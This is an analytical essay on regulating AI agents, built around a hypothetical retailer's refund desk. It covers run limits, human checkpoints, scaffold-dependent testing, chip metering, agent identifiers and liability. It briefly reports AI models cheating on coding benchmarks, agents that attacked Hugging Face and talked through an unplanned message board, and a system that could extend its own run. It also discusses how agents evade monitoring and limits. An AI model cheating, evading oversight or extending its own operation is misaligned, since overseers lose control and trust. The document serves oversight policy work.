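However, a limit doesn't have to end a long task. Avilla's agent kept its files and its place when it reached the cap, so the interruption only delayed the work. A pause like this is also a better point for human review than a request before every action, because it happens rarely and the reviewer can look at a whole stretch of work. The law would have to require that only a person can raise the limit. Avilla suggests that a "supervisor process" could decide whether a paused session continues, and if that process is another program, the system could keep extending its own run.

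The objection about short runs is right that limits on steps, time and computation are a poor guide to how much harm an action can do. The best reply is to keep those limits loose and put tight limits on effects. A research agent that can only read public documents could run for a week, while an agent that can pay money or delete records would have a low limit on each payment or deletion and another on the daily total. The European trading rules similarly combine caps on individual orders with a count of repetitions.

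At the refund desk, 400 unreviewed payments of £15 come to £6,000 on a normal day. If the scheduler began paying £15 every second by mistake, the £7,500 limit would stop it after 500 payments, or 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Without the limit, the desk would pay out £54,000 in an hour. But if the desk overpaid every customer by £3, the daily total would be £7,200 and the limit would never stop it, so the retailer would still need a clerk to check a sample of the payments.

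## Should regulators test whole systems instead of single models?

Checkpoints and run limits contain a system that misbehaves, while a test can reveal the problem before anyone relies on the system, but only if it includes the parts of the system that cause it. Suppose the company that supplies the refund desk's language model tries it on a thousand complaints and finds every draft polite, lawful and sensible. The desk's worst behavior is to try another account on file when a card payment fails. The test can't reveal this because it involves no payment interface, failed payments or second attempts.

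### What a model test leaves out

The software around a model, which researchers call its *scaffold* or *harness*, includes the orchestration, the standing instructions and the connections to memory and tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an idea from control engineering to explain why the scaffold matters. A language model sees only the text that the scaffold gives it. It remembers earlier steps only if the scaffold repeats them, and it can correct a mistake only if the scaffold reports it. On a long task, a system's ability to notice errors and recover from them therefore depends heavily on software that a test of the model alone omits.

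Testing only the refund desk's model would leave out the store of past cases, the payment interface and the scheduler. The store could turn one successful fraud into a precedent. Customers' own AI agents might make this worse by learning which complaints the desk pays and sending more of them.

Miehling and colleagues argue that the field focuses on individual models and so underestimates both what agents can do and the risks they pose. A language model on its own has learned which responses tend to go with which prompts. A system that acts and observes the results may begin to learn what causes what, even if the model inside it stays the same.

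### One model in different software

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how much the scaffold matters by running five models in three scaffolds. The models answered 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The first scaffold had the model alternate between thinking and acting, the second had it take the roles of planner, actor and rater in turn, and the third had it write a complete plan before acting.

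On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6. The Opus figure excludes runs spoiled by a software bug, and counting those as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work. The distinction hardly matters to a regulator, because a test of the bare model would omit both the tools and the scaffold.

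Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models in the study, gained the most from the two structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Scaffolds may therefore continue to affect performance as models improve.

The gaps were even larger in other comparisons. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 test runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues report from these results that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of coding tasks in one scaffold and 34% in another. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% with the same switch.

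*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the refund desk, using simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer. Changing only the scaffold moved one OpenAI model's score by 27 points. But there were only 15 tasks, so the score moved by 4 tasks, and chance alone could account for a difference of about 2.

Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that among leading models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice of model. In one standard scaffold, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on a coding benchmark. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Anthropic's own raised its score by 9.5 points. These examples support their thesis, but the size of the gap depends on which scaffolds one compares. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the effect also varies by benchmark. On a scale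 where 1 means different scaffolds rank the models identically, agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific results.

### Does the scaffold change safety too?

The experiments so far measured how often a system succeeds, but a system that succeeds more often isn't necessarily more dangerous. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured safety directly by giving six models, both on their own and in three scaffolds, questions that test for bias, untruthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

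Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently because this removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. On the sycophancy questions, that scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) found that the scaffold had less effect on cheating. GPT-5.4's rate of cheating rose from 51% in its maker's own coding scaffold to 58% in a shared one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71% to 67%. Neither change was statistically significant.

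There is good evidence that the scaffold affects what a system can do, but only mixed evidence that it makes a model behave worse. Gringras still concludes that each configuration needs its own safety test, because large changes in opposite directions offset each other in the averages. That seems right, and the case is stronger for a system that can spend money, since none of Gringras's questions involved a model with money to spend.

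Model tests remain worthwhile because a flaw in a model affects every system that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data. Its provider can fix the problem once, which is more reliable than asking thousands of customers to build the same filter. A regulator needs both kinds of test, and the harder question is who should test the finished system.

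### What the EU asks of model providers

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already requires something close to a system test for models that pose systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the corresponding parts of the AI Act.

Under that chapter, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a provider must evaluate its model with tools and a scaffold as well as alone. The tests must be open-ended, so that they can reveal the limits of the model's abilities and any that nobody expected. For example, the provider might place the model in an agent that pursues a goal over many actions, instead of only checking its answers to single questions. The provider must always consider four risks:

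- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The Code's list of possible sources of such risks includes adaptive learning, as well as collusion or failed coordination with other AI systems. A provider that tested only one agent at a time would therefore not fully follow the Code.

The quality of the scaffold matters too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires providers to use at least state-of-the-art methods for drawing out what a model can do, matched to its expected use and to the abilities of people who might misuse it. So a provider can't test a model in a poor scaffold and declare it harmless if criminals could easily build a better one.

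However, these tests use systems that the provider assembles for testing. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Its drafters assumed that this meant about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act. The supplier of the refund desk's model might be one of them, and might even test the model in its own customer-service agent. But it couldn't test the retailer's store of past cases or the engineer's scheduler, because it has never seen either.

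Gardhouse and colleagues make the same point about model providers in general. Firms that make an agent's tools are usually neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so the Act governs them mainly through their contracts with companies that build high-risk systems.

Outside the high-risk category, the Act does not require anyone to assess the finished agent's safety, so the public depends on what developers choose to test and publish. For the AI Agent Index, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere collected information on 67 agents from public documents and correspondence with developers. Noam Kolt, who co-led the project, reports in *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that most developers released code and documentation, but fewer than 20% disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation.

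Some developers may have tested their agents without publishing the results, so these figures measure disclosure, not testing. They date from April 2025 or earlier, and the market has changed a great deal since. Three-quarters of the agents specialised in operating computers or helping to write software. A refund desk that a retailer built for itself would probably not appear in any such index.

### Rules for a product that keeps changing

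Gardhouse and colleagues see a more basic problem than the missing duty to test. They think the AI Act is "artifact-centric", meaning that it treats a model or system as a fixed object whose risks can be identified before release and assigned to a particular company. The Act classifies systems by intended use and models largely by the computation used in training. An agent's risks depend on its current tools, permissions and surroundings, which can change without affecting either classification.

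One alternative is to regulate the developer instead of the product, as California and New York do for companies that build the most advanced models. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this avoids some classification problems, but point out that both laws apply only to large developers and might not cover a dangerous agent from a small one. They would rather regulators look at the tools and permissions an agent receives and at the areas of law that already govern its surroundings, such as contract, tort and financial regulation.

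This is persuasive about timing, because an assessment before release can only cover the system as it was then. But regulators still have to choose what to test. A regulator that examines the whole desk, with its permissions and payment accounts, is testing more than the model, and it still needs to know what counts as part of the desk and who is responsible for it.

Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight must shift towards the orchestration layer, where agents interact and new risks arise. Orchestration software can pause for human approval, or detect that a tool has failed and try again with a new strategy. Inspectors can also use its records to see which actions belong to the same case, which the model's supplier may be unable to tell.

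Hacker and Holweg also say that agents need testing in the setting where they will operate, because the performance of separate components doesn't show how the whole system will behave. Yet their proposals for the AI Act are modest. They would require a minimum schedule of human review for agents in high-risk uses, and make model providers share information with a customer who becomes legally responsible for such a system.

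They do consider a separate set of duties for "base agents", general-purpose agents that many firms build into their own products. One of their examples is a coding agent that writes security updates and installs them on laptops around the world. It could do enormous damage, but it isn't on the Act's high-risk list, and its model might be too small to count as a systemic risk. Having the developer test such an agent once would be cheaper than having every customer test it. But they argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, that small firms would struggle with another layer of rules, and that cybersecurity and liability law already cover some of the remaining risk. They conclude that reform is not urgent.

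That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own example and the experiments above. If a scaffold can double a model's success rate, the model's provider can't easily judge what somebody else's agent can do.

Oversight through orchestration also has limits. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) points out that orchestration can enforce only requirements that software can check from the information available while it runs. The refund desk's scheduler could check that an account belongs to the customer, but it couldn't easily assess whether the retailer's refund policy is fair, or whether the desk has gradually become less generous to customers who write poor English.

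A system may also have no single orchestrator to inspect. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* distinguishes groups of agents under one provider's control from interactions between agents that belong to different organisations. If a shopper's agent negotiates with the refund desk, neither side's software records the exchange from both ends. Even one company's orchestration can be incomplete. The OpenAI agents in July 2026, for example, communicated through a message board that nobody had built for them.

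### Twelve thousand refund desks

Testing every system the retailer could build would take regulators 512 days, at one hour per system and one system at a time. The retailer can choose among three language models, any combination of ten tools (2^10 = 1,024 possible sets) and four memory settings (nothing, the current case, the past month or everything), which makes 3 × 1,024 × 4 = 12,288 possible systems. An eleventh tool would double both the number of systems and the testing time.

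The cost would also be disproportionate. Kapoor and Stroebl's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, testing every version of the desk on 100 complaints would cost about $2.3 million.

An inspector could test only the most powerful version, with all ten tools and a full memory. This takes three tests, one for each model, but it assumes that if the desk passes them, the simpler versions should be safe too. That assumption can fail because removing a tool sometimes makes a system more dangerous, as it might if the tool is a button for asking a clerk. Extra tools can also make a model perform worse. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

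The inspector would therefore have to search for the most harmful version instead of assuming that the largest one is the most harmful. That effort is justified for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but for the refund desk it would mean judging the retailer by tools it has never connected.

Alternatively, the regulator could approve a range of versions and require a new test only for changes outside it. If the retailer commits to one model, two memory settings and four tools, each of which can be on or off, there are 1 × 2 × 2^4 = 32 possible versions of the desk. Testing each one on 100 complaints would cost about $5,900 at the same price. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would work similarly.

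An approved range works best if software enforces it, for example by refusing to connect a tool that isn't on the list. Even then, the system can leave the range without the retailer knowing. The supplier might update the model without changing its name, or the maker of an approved tool might add the ability to send money abroad. Suppliers would have to give notice of such changes, and the retailer would need a way to keep using the old version until it had tested the new one.

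Monitoring after release doesn't require a list of versions, because it covers whichever one is in use. It is also better at finding rare faults. If a fault affects 1 case in 1,000, a test of 100 complaints has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a desk that handles 500 cases a day will encounter it every two days on average. Gardhouse and colleagues favour this kind of continuous visibility over one-off reports. Hacker and Holweg warn that people may be unable to follow a fast agent in real time, so software would have to do part of the monitoring.

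Monitoring, however, finds a fault only after it has affected someone. An approved range with monitoring would therefore suit the refund desk, where each mistake is small. For an agent that could shut down a power grid, searching for the worst case is worth the effort.

### When to test again

The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count, so the rule works rather like an approved range.

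The personnel department's recruitment system is high-risk. It probably needs a new assessment if someone connects a tool that searches applicants' social media, but it doesn't need one if someone corrects a spelling mistake in its instructions. The decision is harder when the system changes without anyone modifying it. As the store of past applications grows, the model draws on different precedents and may begin to favor different applicants.

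*AI Agents Under EU Law* calls this behavioural drift and examines where expected adaptation ends and substantial modification begins. It concludes that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. This standard is demanding because it applies even when the drift is harmless, but a provider that can't trace how its system has changed would struggle to show that the system still complies.

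The paper advises providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. It argues that these matter more than the agent's internal design, because most agents are designed in much the same way. An up-to-date inventory would show the new social media tool but not a shift in which applicants the system favors, because no item on the list would change.

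To trace that shift, the provider could keep 200 old applications and run them through the system every week. It should compare the results with those of the version it originally assessed. Suppose the provider must retest if more than 5% of the decisions differ, and a further 2% change each week. Comparing with the original version would trigger a retest in the third week, when 6% differ, while comparing with the previous week would never trigger one.

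Different rules apply to the model. Hacker and Holweg report that, under the Commission's guidelines, adding tools, memory or orchestration generally does not count as modifying a general-purpose model. A company becomes the provider of a new model mainly by changing the numbers inside it, using at least about a third as much computation as the original training. The engineer's scheduler did not change those numbers, so it would not have led to a new test under these rules or the rules for high-risk systems.

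## Who could enforce such rules?

Someone has to notice that an engineer has added a scheduler before anyone can retest the refund desk. Caps, checkpoints and run limits also need someone who can see what a system is doing and stop it. Several firms handle part of every refund, and each knows something different about it.

### What each firm can see

Suppose the desk refunds a customer £100 for a pair of boots. The company that made the chips running the language model normally doesn't find out, because its involvement ended when it sold the chips.

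The cloud company that owns the chips knows a little more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware methods for governing AI. The most ready include the records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as the type of chip, the hours used and the power drawn. Cloud companies can also suspend a customer's account. But their records don't show what a computation was for. Software has recognised AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. The refund desk doesn't train anything, so its computing would probably look like a chatbot's to the cloud company.

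The model's provider sees the complaint and the plan, though not necessarily the clerk's approval or the payment. It can refuse the request or close the retailer's account.

The retailer could see everything, because it both assembled the desk and uses it. When a software firm assembles a system and a shop uses it, the software firm knows how the parts fit together but may never hear that the shop has turned approvals off. The retailer has all of this information, but nobody has looked at it. The retailer also has the most to lose from a bad report, so a regulator can't rely on its word alone.

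When an AI agent issues a refund, the payment firm sees the amount, the recipient and the time, and it can block the transfer whichever model the agent uses. It can't tell whether the customer deserved the refund, because it never sees the complaint. An app store has less control. It can refuse to list an agent, but a system that a retailer builds for itself never goes through a store.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

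Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, examine three ways to give outsiders a fuller picture.

An *agent identifier* is a label on an agent's output, such as a payment request. It can show that an agent was involved or identify which one, and it can link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, tools, user and developer. If customers reported that the desk was paying fraudsters, a regulator could look up the identifier on those payments, find the retailer on the card and ask the retailer to shut the desk down. A bank could also refuse requests from agents without an identifier.

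*Real-time monitoring* uses software to check an agent's actions as they happen and to flag or block some of them. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap, because the software has to apply them immediately. It can also combine information about several agents, which might reveal price collusion. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing an agent after an unusually large transaction until its user confirms it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud.

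*Activity logs* record an agent's inputs and outputs so that people can investigate later. A monitor would probably let a £3 overpayment through, but investigators could spot the pattern in a log of several hundred cases. Chan and colleagues point out that investigators may need to combine the logs of two agents if one continues the other's work. Each time the scheduler restarts the refund desk, the new run continues the previous run's work, so separate logs for each run would hide how long the desk had been working on a case.

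All three measures can intrude on privacy. If an agent handles someone's shopping, letters and bank account, information about the agent reveals a lot about that person. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse this information for surveillance, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because their activity passes through a central company. Business customers also want to keep their work confidential, so some model providers offer accounts without logs, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours when Chan and colleagues wrote. That is long enough to catch some abuse but too short to trace harm that builds up over months.

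Their main remedy is to limit how much detail each person can see. A regulator might receive monthly totals from the refund desk and have to show a compelling need before seeing a customer's name. The American regulator of commodity trading similarly collects identifying information on traders above a certain size, to add up the accounts they hold with different brokers. A regulator could use the same method to enforce a run limit on a company that spreads its agents across several suppliers.

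### What companies have built since

Much of the recent work on the three measures concerns identifiers. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare uses to recognise agents. An agent's operator registers a public cryptographic key and signs each request with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature. A valid signature shows who sent the request but not whether a language model was acting, because an ordinary script could use the same key.

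*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google Cloud ties each agent's identity to the environment it runs in, so that an agent can't reuse stolen credentials. For a regulator, knowing who owns the agent matters more. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, that would bind an agent's credentials to the person or organisation responsible for it. The draft is an individual submission, not an agreed standard. *AgentDID* (2026) reports that the frameworks through which agents interact generally still lack effective authentication.

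An agent can also avoid identification by logging in with its user's password. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) explain that online identity is built around accounts, so a log may show which account acted, but not which agent used it, on whose authority or through which tools. They recommend keeping records of who authorised an agent, where it ran and how its configuration changed, similar to the lists of components that some software suppliers provide.

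The EU's Code of Practice mentions ways to identify agents and monitor incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that it lets model providers decide whether such measures are suitable.

### Metering computation through chips

Aguirre would enforce limits through the chips. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, would license a certain amount of computation, and the chip would need new permission after using that amount.

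A cluster of roughly 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform 10^18 operations per second. A licence for 8.64 × 10^22 operations would last it one day, so the governor could stop the cluster within a day by refusing to renew it. Smaller licences would allow a faster stop. To prevent one company or government from holding this power alone, the chips could require signatures from, say, three out of five governors.

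In Aguirre's example of how to introduce the scheme, only computing clusters at or above a set speed would need regular permission. A retailer that ran a language model on a few chips of its own would be exempt. If it ran the model in a large data centre instead, withholding permission would also cut off every other customer using the same chips.

A chip can also enforce only what it can count. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a signed licence with a budget and an expiry date, which the chip could check offline. The budget has to be in units such as operations, tokens, running time or tool calls. Such a budget could limit steps or computation, but not the value of refunds.

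Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that the relevant chips already had the hardware for a first version. A year later, Ansari rated on-chip metering as still needing research and development. H100 chips count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and people can access them through the chip's firmware. Both assessments could be right, since a counter good enough for a cooperative company may be useless against one that wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that full metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If chip makers started in January 2027, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

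Checking a chip's location is easier. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari considers this achievable in the near term, and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated it on H100s.

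The US Congress is considering such a rule in the Chip Security Act, which aims to detect advanced chips that smugglers divert to China and could become part of the annual defence bill. Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, that it could implement the rule, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). An industry group that includes Nvidia had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would accept periodic audits instead of electronic tracking, and that a company could move chips before an expected inspection.

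The bill is far more modest than Aguirre's plan. Foster originally also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported before the bill was introduced. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes text stating that the bill does not require a kill switch. Knowing which country a chip is in would help enforce export controls, but it would not show how autonomous the software on the chip is.

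### Regulators' powers and staff

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. If the retailer's personnel department built its recruitment system on a model bought from another company, a national authority would be responsible for the system and the AI Office for the model. If one company made both, the AI Office would be responsible for both, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it would still need national authorities to carry out coercive measures on their territory.

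On paper, these bodies can inspect premises without notice, demand documents, fine companies, have a product withdrawn and, under certain conditions, obtain source code. They can also examine a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, which is useful against accidental agents. However, most providers assess their own systems, and no regulator has to approve a system before it goes on sale. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them, so even a conscientious retailer might get its classification wrong.

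The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which promote AI instead of regulating it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the office with METR, which had 30 staff to study only some of the risks from agents. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. The office also has no clear plan for getting the computing power it would need to test advanced models.

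National authorities face the same difficulties. A German draft law proposed 100 posts for the country's authority. If each person inspected one system a week, they would inspect about 5,000 a year, but some will have to advise businesses and supervise trials instead. The US bureau that enforces export controls has so few resources that stopping chip smuggling has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

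A regulator with so few inspectors will do better with rules it can enforce through a small number of banks, cloud companies and model providers than with rules that require visiting every retailer.

### Models that people run in private

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and run it on their own computers. Neither the developer nor a cloud company can then see what it does. The user can also delete any step limit or approval request in the surrounding software. Chan and colleagues add that someone could build an agent from several suppliers' systems, none of which seemed important enough to monitor.

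They suggest two remaining ways to reach such agents. Anyone running a vast number of them will probably rent chips, and the cloud company could ask for proof that the agents have identifiers. Agents also need outside services. The refund desk, for example, has to use a payment firm even if its model runs in the retailer's basement, so a limit on payments would still hold.

An agent can get around a service's checks by using the website as a person would. Tang and Saadé think puzzles such as CAPTCHAs are not enough to stop agents that behave like people. A bank could require proof of human identity for risky actions, but honest customers would have to give up some privacy, and an agent might forge or steal the documents.

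Strict checks could also make the largest AI companies more powerful. If banks accepted agents only from approved suppliers, customers would have to use those agents even if they were intrusive or worked badly in the customer's language. Chan and colleagues propose free identifiers for independent users, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. They would also consider requiring identifiers only for the riskiest services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens.

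This does not cover agents that do harm without permission from any such service. For example, a privately run agent that writes malicious software may not reach a checkpoint until it attacks someone's computer.

### Systems used only by the company that built them

Chan and colleagues count a company's internal use of an agent as deployment, and think visibility to outsiders may matter most when many others rely on the company, as with a bank or cloud provider. AI developers are at least as hard to supervise as these companies. OpenAI was the model provider, assembler and user of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigators could study the transcripts only because OpenAI gave them access afterwards.

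European law requires a company to notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. But under the Code of Practice, the company does not have to submit its detailed report on the model's tests and safeguards until it puts the model on the market. A developer could therefore use a model internally for months while the AI Office knew little more than that it existed. Making the report due when employees first give the model real work would close much of this gap.

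Regulators would also need a way to find companies that never notify them. Chip records might reveal a large amount of computation, but not what the agents were doing with it. Employees know more, and EU law protects those who report breaches of the AI Act.

### Systems assembled across borders

Suppose the retailer is British and uses its recruitment system to hire staff in Dublin. An American company supplies the model, the system runs on computers in Singapore, and a small firm in Brazil maintains the tool that searches social media. The EU AI Act still applies because it covers systems whose output is used in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

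Once the high-risk rules take effect, the Irish authority could order the retailer to stop using the system in Ireland. It would have much more trouble getting records from Brazil, particularly because the Act mostly leaves toolmakers' obligations to private contracts. Aguirre considers the Act's enforcement weak even against American companies. Ansari warns that a strict rule for cloud providers might also push customers towards countries with looser rules.

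Divided records make accidents harder to report as well as to investigate. Providers have to report a serious incident once someone can establish a causal link to their system or model. If the tool returned the wrong person's profile and the model then rejected an applicant because of it, each company might hold only some of the records needed to establish that link. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information European authorities already collect. That would help the Irish authority learn what its German counterpart knows, but the tool's logs would still be in Brazil.

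A regulator can get further by concentrating on the firms within its reach. It could forbid the retailer to use any tool whose maker won't agree to share its logs, which would give the Brazilian firm a commercial reason to cooperate.

### The four alternatives compared

The table compares how each kind of rule might work in practice. The entries are judgements. The checkpoint and run limit are assumed to be part of a service outside the system they restrict, such as the payment interface.

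| Rule | Who checks | Record that proves compliance | Easiest way to escape | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on autonomy and generality | A licensing authority, helped by cloud companies | Computation accounts and an approved safety case | Use better algorithms to stay under the threshold, or describe the system as narrow or passive | Some products arrive late or never |
| Human checkpoint | The service that carries out the action, with inspectors sampling its records | A log of who approved what, when, and what they saw | Approve everything without reading it | Delays, and the wages of reviewers |
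| Run limit | The service that keeps the count | The running total and a list of refused actions | Divide the work among accounts or suppliers | Occasional pauses |
| Whole-system test | An independent tester, supervised by a regulator | A test report tied to particular versions | Change the system after the test | Higher prices and slower updates |

Run limits look easiest to enforce today if they count money or some other effect at a service the system can't avoid. A payment firm can apply such a limit without knowing which model the retailer uses, where it runs or what anyone intended. A limit on steps or computation would be much harder to enforce, because a user with an open-weight model can remove it.

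Checkpoints come second. The same payment firm could refuse any large refund that lacked a clerk's approval. An inspector could confirm that the approval existed, but would find it much harder to prove that the clerk had thought about it.

I would put whole-system tests third, because regulators struggle to hire the skilled testers required and the results go out of date. I would put caps last, because inspectors have no reliable measure of autonomy or generality, computation is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do, and the chips that could enforce a limit against an unwilling company don't exist yet.

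The ranking would change if a rule covered only the few companies that train the most capable models. A regulator could place inspectors in each one, making tests and caps far more practical than they are for thousands of retailers. The rules are also ranked by ease of enforcement, not by how much harm they would prevent. A payment limit is easy to enforce partly because it covers only payments, while a cap could stop a dangerous system before anyone finished building it.

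## Could liability for harm make both intent and autonomy unnecessary?

The law could make somebody pay when an AI system does harm, instead of requiring inspections in advance. Nobody would have to classify the refund desk, score its autonomy or find out what the retailer meant to build. Injured customers would start the cases themselves, which would help regulators with few inspectors.

Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the system best. Suppose the unattended desk's mistakes cost customers £60,000 a year, and a part-time clerk on £20,000 would cut that to £15,000. The retailer saves £20,000 by doing without the clerk if customers bear the losses, but saves £25,000 by hiring one if it has to bear them itself. The retailer might also find a cheaper fix that no regulator would have thought to require.

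### Agents without intentions

One obstacle is that parts of the law make people liable only if they had a certain state of mind. An American politician who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model that invents a criminal record for the politician has no such state of mind, so a firm might escape liability by using software to make such statements.

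*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes regulating AI with objective standards, which judge conduct instead of intent. Courts already apply such standards to people. A driver who meant well is still negligent if a reasonable person would have driven more carefully.

Ayres and Balkin suggest two ways to apply this to AI. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of care. That standard would be higher than ordinary care where the law already expects more of humans, such as people who manage someone else's money, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with software.

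Under this scheme, a firm can be liable because it used an AI agent to act on its behalf, because it designed, trained or supervised the agent carelessly, or because it hosted the agent for others despite foreseeable risks. Each firm's duty depends on its role. If one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third offers it to the public, all three could owe different duties to a person the model defames. The designers would have to test the model, filter harmful output, and keep the model and its filters up to date. Warning users would not excuse a careless design.

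Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's actual thoughts mainly to protect their freedom. Speakers who risked punishment for honest mistakes might stay silent on matters of public interest, whereas software has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They are right about software, but fear of liability can lead the company behind it to withdraw a useful service along with a dangerous one, and this matters more under a stricter standard.

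In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose instead that courts weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, so their approach would make evidence of agency relevant in court. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a customer of the refund desk could win without such evidence.

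### Who pays for a drained account?

Suppose the desk wrongly concludes that a customer has received the same refund twice, and takes £400 back from the bank account on file. The bank's confirmation never reaches the store of past cases, so the scheduler runs the case again and the desk takes another £400. After ten runs it has taken £4,000 and the account is empty.

Under *negligence*, the customer has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. The retailer is the obvious defendant because it connected a language model to customers' accounts without a limit or a review, while the model's supplier may have taken reasonable care.

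However, the customer has lost only money. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, nobody may be liable under existing negligence law. The refund customer can probably still sue the retailer for breach of contract or reclaim money it took by mistake. But if the desk had emptied a stranger's account because of a mistyped number, the stranger would have no contract to rely on.

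Under *strict liability*, the customer would only have to show that the desk caused the loss. But courts mostly reserve it for abnormally dangerous activities and, in a modified form, for defective products. A refund desk is hardly abnormally dangerous, and Ramakrishnan reports that no American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. Even if it is, product liability would not cover a system that the retailer built for itself and never sold. To impose strict liability for the desk, a legislature would have to write a new rule and specify who pays.

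*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, however careful the employer was. The retailer is already liable in this way for its engineer's carelessness. Extending the rule to the desk is harder, because the rule requires a wrongful act by the employee, and it is unclear what counts as wrongful for a program. One answer, similar to Ayres and Balkin's, is to judge the program by the standard for a human clerk. A clerk who took £400 from the same customer ten times would clearly fail that standard.

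Ramakrishnan thinks vicarious liability for AI models raises serious conceptual problems and would extend negligence law instead. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. If a model had clearly malfunctioned, an injured person could also take the case to a jury without separate evidence that the developer had been careless.

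The retailer could not escape under any of these rules merely by proving that it never meant to build an agent.

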